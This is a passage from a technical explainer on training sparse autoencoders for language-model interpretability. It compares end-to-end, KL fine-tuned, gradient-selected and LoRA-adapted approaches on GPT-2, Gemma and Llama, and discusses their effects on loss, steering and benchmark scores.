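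Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the SAEs from Braun and colleagues by adding a latent's feature direction to layer 6 activations, on texts where the latent was inactive, and measuring the change in the model's predictions. At an L0 of about 30, directions from the output-only SAE had the smallest effect of the three kinds, although end-to-end directions should have the largest effect if end-to-end training finds the directions that matter most to the model. Directions from the SAE that also matched later activations had less effect than standard ones when the added vector was short, but the gap narrowed as the vector grew.

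Lee and Heimersheim suspect that output-only training spreads feature directions into parts of the activation space that real activations rarely occupy. Their test is limited because it averages over all tokens and adds features where they are absent instead of removing them where they are present. Comparing at equal L0 may also be unfair. Still, the test does not support the idea that directions learned from the output control the output more strongly.

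The two kinds of SAE also differed in their reconstruction errors. Lee and Heimersheim moved each activation towards its reconstruction and then beyond it. For end-to-end SAEs, the model's predictions hardly changed until the activation had moved a distance of about 50, and then changed sharply. For standard SAEs, the predictions changed in much the same way as when the activation was moved in a realistic random direction. End-to-end SAEs had evidently learned to make errors that have little effect on the model's predictions.

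A low KL divergence on ordinary text is weak evidence about an SAE's features. Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen random parts had KL divergences similar to those of fully trained ones.

### A short fine-tune after ordinary training

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error for most of the run and added the output loss only for the last 25 million tokens. The fine-tuning loss is

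$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}},$$

with $\alpha$ recalculated for every batch. If the reconstruction error is 40 and the KL divergence 0.1, $\alpha$ is 400 and the total loss stays at 40. Any sparsity penalty therefore keeps its relative strength, and there is no new weight to tune. This is convenient because the ratio between the two losses ranged from 50 to 1,000 across models, layers and ways of scaling the activations.

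The fine-tune removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in cross-entropy loss that the SAE had caused. Karvonen also compared it with full end-to-end training, which here meant using both losses throughout. The comparison used Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of about 65,000 latents and 500 million training tokens. The fine-tuned SAEs did as well or better at $k = 40$, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At $k = 20$ they did worse and were still improving when training ended. At $k = 160$, even ordinary training without the fine-tune matched or slightly beat full end-to-end training.

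The savings can be much larger when several SAEs share the same data. Ordinary training can run the model once, stop at the layer of interest and reuse the stored activations for every SAE. With the output loss, every SAE needs its own passes through the whole model. Karvonen estimates that, for six SAEs at a middle layer, running the model takes up to 48 times as much computation with the output loss as with ordinary training.

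The fine-tune seems to correct a simple error. Restricting the changes to the SAE's weight matrices to rank 2 still gave more than half the benefit. Leaving the SAE unchanged and adding a small correction after it gave about 60 per cent of it, but adding the same correction to the fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further improvement. Ordinary training must therefore already find latents that can support much better predictions.

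Fine-tuning with KL alone gave almost the same loss on new text as keeping the reconstruction term, but much worse reconstruction. The reconstruction term therefore has little effect on the loss, and it limits how far the autoencoder can match the model's output through activations that differ from the originals.

The fine-tune had mixed effects on feature quality. On SAEBench, it improved sparse probing and RAVEL scores for ReLU SAEs but lowered SCR. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent, with SCR and TPP rising and RAVEL falling. Chanin's audit gives little reason to trust SCR or TPP, so the opposite changes in RAVEL are more informative.

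Full end-to-end SAEs did clearly worse than ordinary ones on RAVEL and feature absorption, despite similar cross-entropy. An SAE can therefore preserve the model's output as a whole without giving precise control over individual facts. Karvonen suggests that training on consecutive tokens from the same text may have harmed these SAEs, since output-based training can't shuffle tokens. Increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 texts made little difference to fine-tuned SAEs, which counts somewhat against this explanation. He also suggests that the model's real features may be more entangled than the features that score well on the benchmarks.

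Later work has used output-based training mainly as a comparison. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) includes one SAE trained to preserve predictions at the tokens whose activations it replaces, and another trained to preserve predictions at the tokens that follow. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses a fixed KL weight of 0.1 and fine-tunes only the decoder, so each latent is active on the same texts as before and its existing description still applies. Automated interpretability and sparse probing scores therefore can't reflect any effect of this kind of fine-tuning.

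Inserting an SAE can change the model's output much more at some layers than at others. In examples from *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), an SAE at layer 12 caused a KL divergence above 7.5 and made the model predict an exclamation mark instead of a word. At layer 24, the divergence was as low as 0.01. Measuring the divergence first would show whether fine-tuning could improve a given SAE much.

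### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

The output can also influence which latents are active, without entering the loss. Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that ranks latents by

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\, \lvert d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{model}} \rvert,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the language model's cross-entropy loss. The gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes in the activation, so $z_i\lvert d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{model}}\rvert$ estimates how much the loss would change if latent $i$ were switched off. The SAE still trains on reconstruction error, using the latents this rule selects.

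Suppose the correct word in the example is "is", and the latent for formality has a value of 10 while the latent for number has a value of 1. Ordinary TopK with $k = 1$ keeps the formality latent. The estimated effects on the loss are 0.047 for formality and 0.095 for number, so the gradient SAE keeps the number latent if $\beta$ is above about 190. Real gradients were much smaller, around 0.00002 to 0.00003 along typical directions, and Olmo and colleagues used $\beta = 100{,}000$. With this $\beta$, the gradient term was usually two to three times as large as the latent's own value.

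On GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the model's loss slightly less. Their share of dead latents at an L0 of 32 was 34 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for TopK and 29 per cent for end-to-end SAEs. People rated gradient and TopK latents as similarly interpretable.

Gradient SAEs and TopK SAEs differed most in steering. Olmo and colleagues applied the model's output matrix directly to each feature direction to find the tokens it most favours, then added the direction to activations in arbitrary contexts. On average, gradient SAE latents raised the probability of these tokens over five times as much as TopK latents did, and raised the probability of other tokens less. Most of the gap arose because fewer gradient SAE latents had no effect, not because a few were unusually powerful. This is better evidence of influence over the output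 than a low KL divergence, but the test covered only single tokens, and steering towards broader concepts might give different results.

Selecting latents this way complicates interpretation. Computing the gradient requires running the rest of the model forwards and backwards, even after training. It also requires the token that actually comes next, which the model doesn't have when it makes its prediction. A latent's activity can therefore depend on information that is absent from the activation, and some of the reduction in loss may come from that information.

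Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the SAE unchanged and ranking its latents after training. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to identify influential latents. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use direct logit attribution. They take the difference between the output directions of the right and wrong answers, compute its inner product with a latent's feature direction, and multiply the result by the latent's value. This measure omits any effect that passes through later layers, so its rankings can suggest candidates but cannot replace an intervention.

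### Changing the model to suit the SAE

All of these methods leave the language model as it was. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, do the opposite, freezing the SAE and training the model to work with its reconstructions. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a small correction:

$$h(x) = Wx + ABx.$$

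A matrix with 2,304 rows and columns has about 5.3 million entries. If $A$ has 64 columns and $B$ has 64 rows, together they have about 0.3 million. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, to minimise the KL divergence between the outputs of the adapted model with the SAE and the original model without it.

With 15 million training tokens, this removed 30 to 55 per cent of the loss increase caused by public SAEs for Gemma 2, and it worked better on larger models. Adapting only the layer after the SAE gave 88 per cent of the benefit of adapting all the later layers. Predictions improved on average but got worse on 37 per cent of tokens.

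Adaptation was especially useful with several SAEs in the model at once, a setup that helps researchers trace how latents at different layers affect one another. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation reduced the cross-entropy loss from 7.83 to 2.78. With a single SAE, however, changing the model may be unnecessary. In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

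Feature quality barely changed. For the same SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the score for probing with one latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760, an increase smaller than the smallest reliable difference in Chanin's audit. Scores for automated interpretability and absorption were almost unchanged, and steering with four chosen latents improved slightly. With the SAE removed, the adapted models kept most of their general ability, though the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.0 to 68.8.

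A more radical option is to include an SAE loss in the model's own training, so that the model learns both to predict text and to produce activations that SAEs can reconstruct sparsely. The reconstruction error has to be measured relative to the size of the activations, or the model could reduce it by shrinking the activations. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier projects that trained models and SAEs together and reduced the damage from inserting the SAEs, but only in toy settings. Chen and colleagues also estimate that adapting an existing model is about ten million times cheaper than training one from scratch.

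A low SAE loss would not prove that such a model is easier to understand. As in the earlier example of red and square inputs, an SAE can represent a common combination with one active latent instead of two. A model trained to suit its SAE could learn to represent combinations in this way, which would make the SAE look better and hide the simpler features.

Findings about an adapted model may not hold for the original model. The adapted model's later layers have been trained on the SAE's reconstructions, so a latent may affect its output even if the latent's direction has no effect in the original. Chen and colleagues found that adaptation brought later activations slightly closer to those of the original model, which suggests that the adapted model does not compute its output very differently. But similar activations on ordinary text do not guarantee similar responses when someone changes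 a latent. Making the same change in both models and comparing the results would test this directly. Differences between the models matter less if the adapted model is the one people will use.
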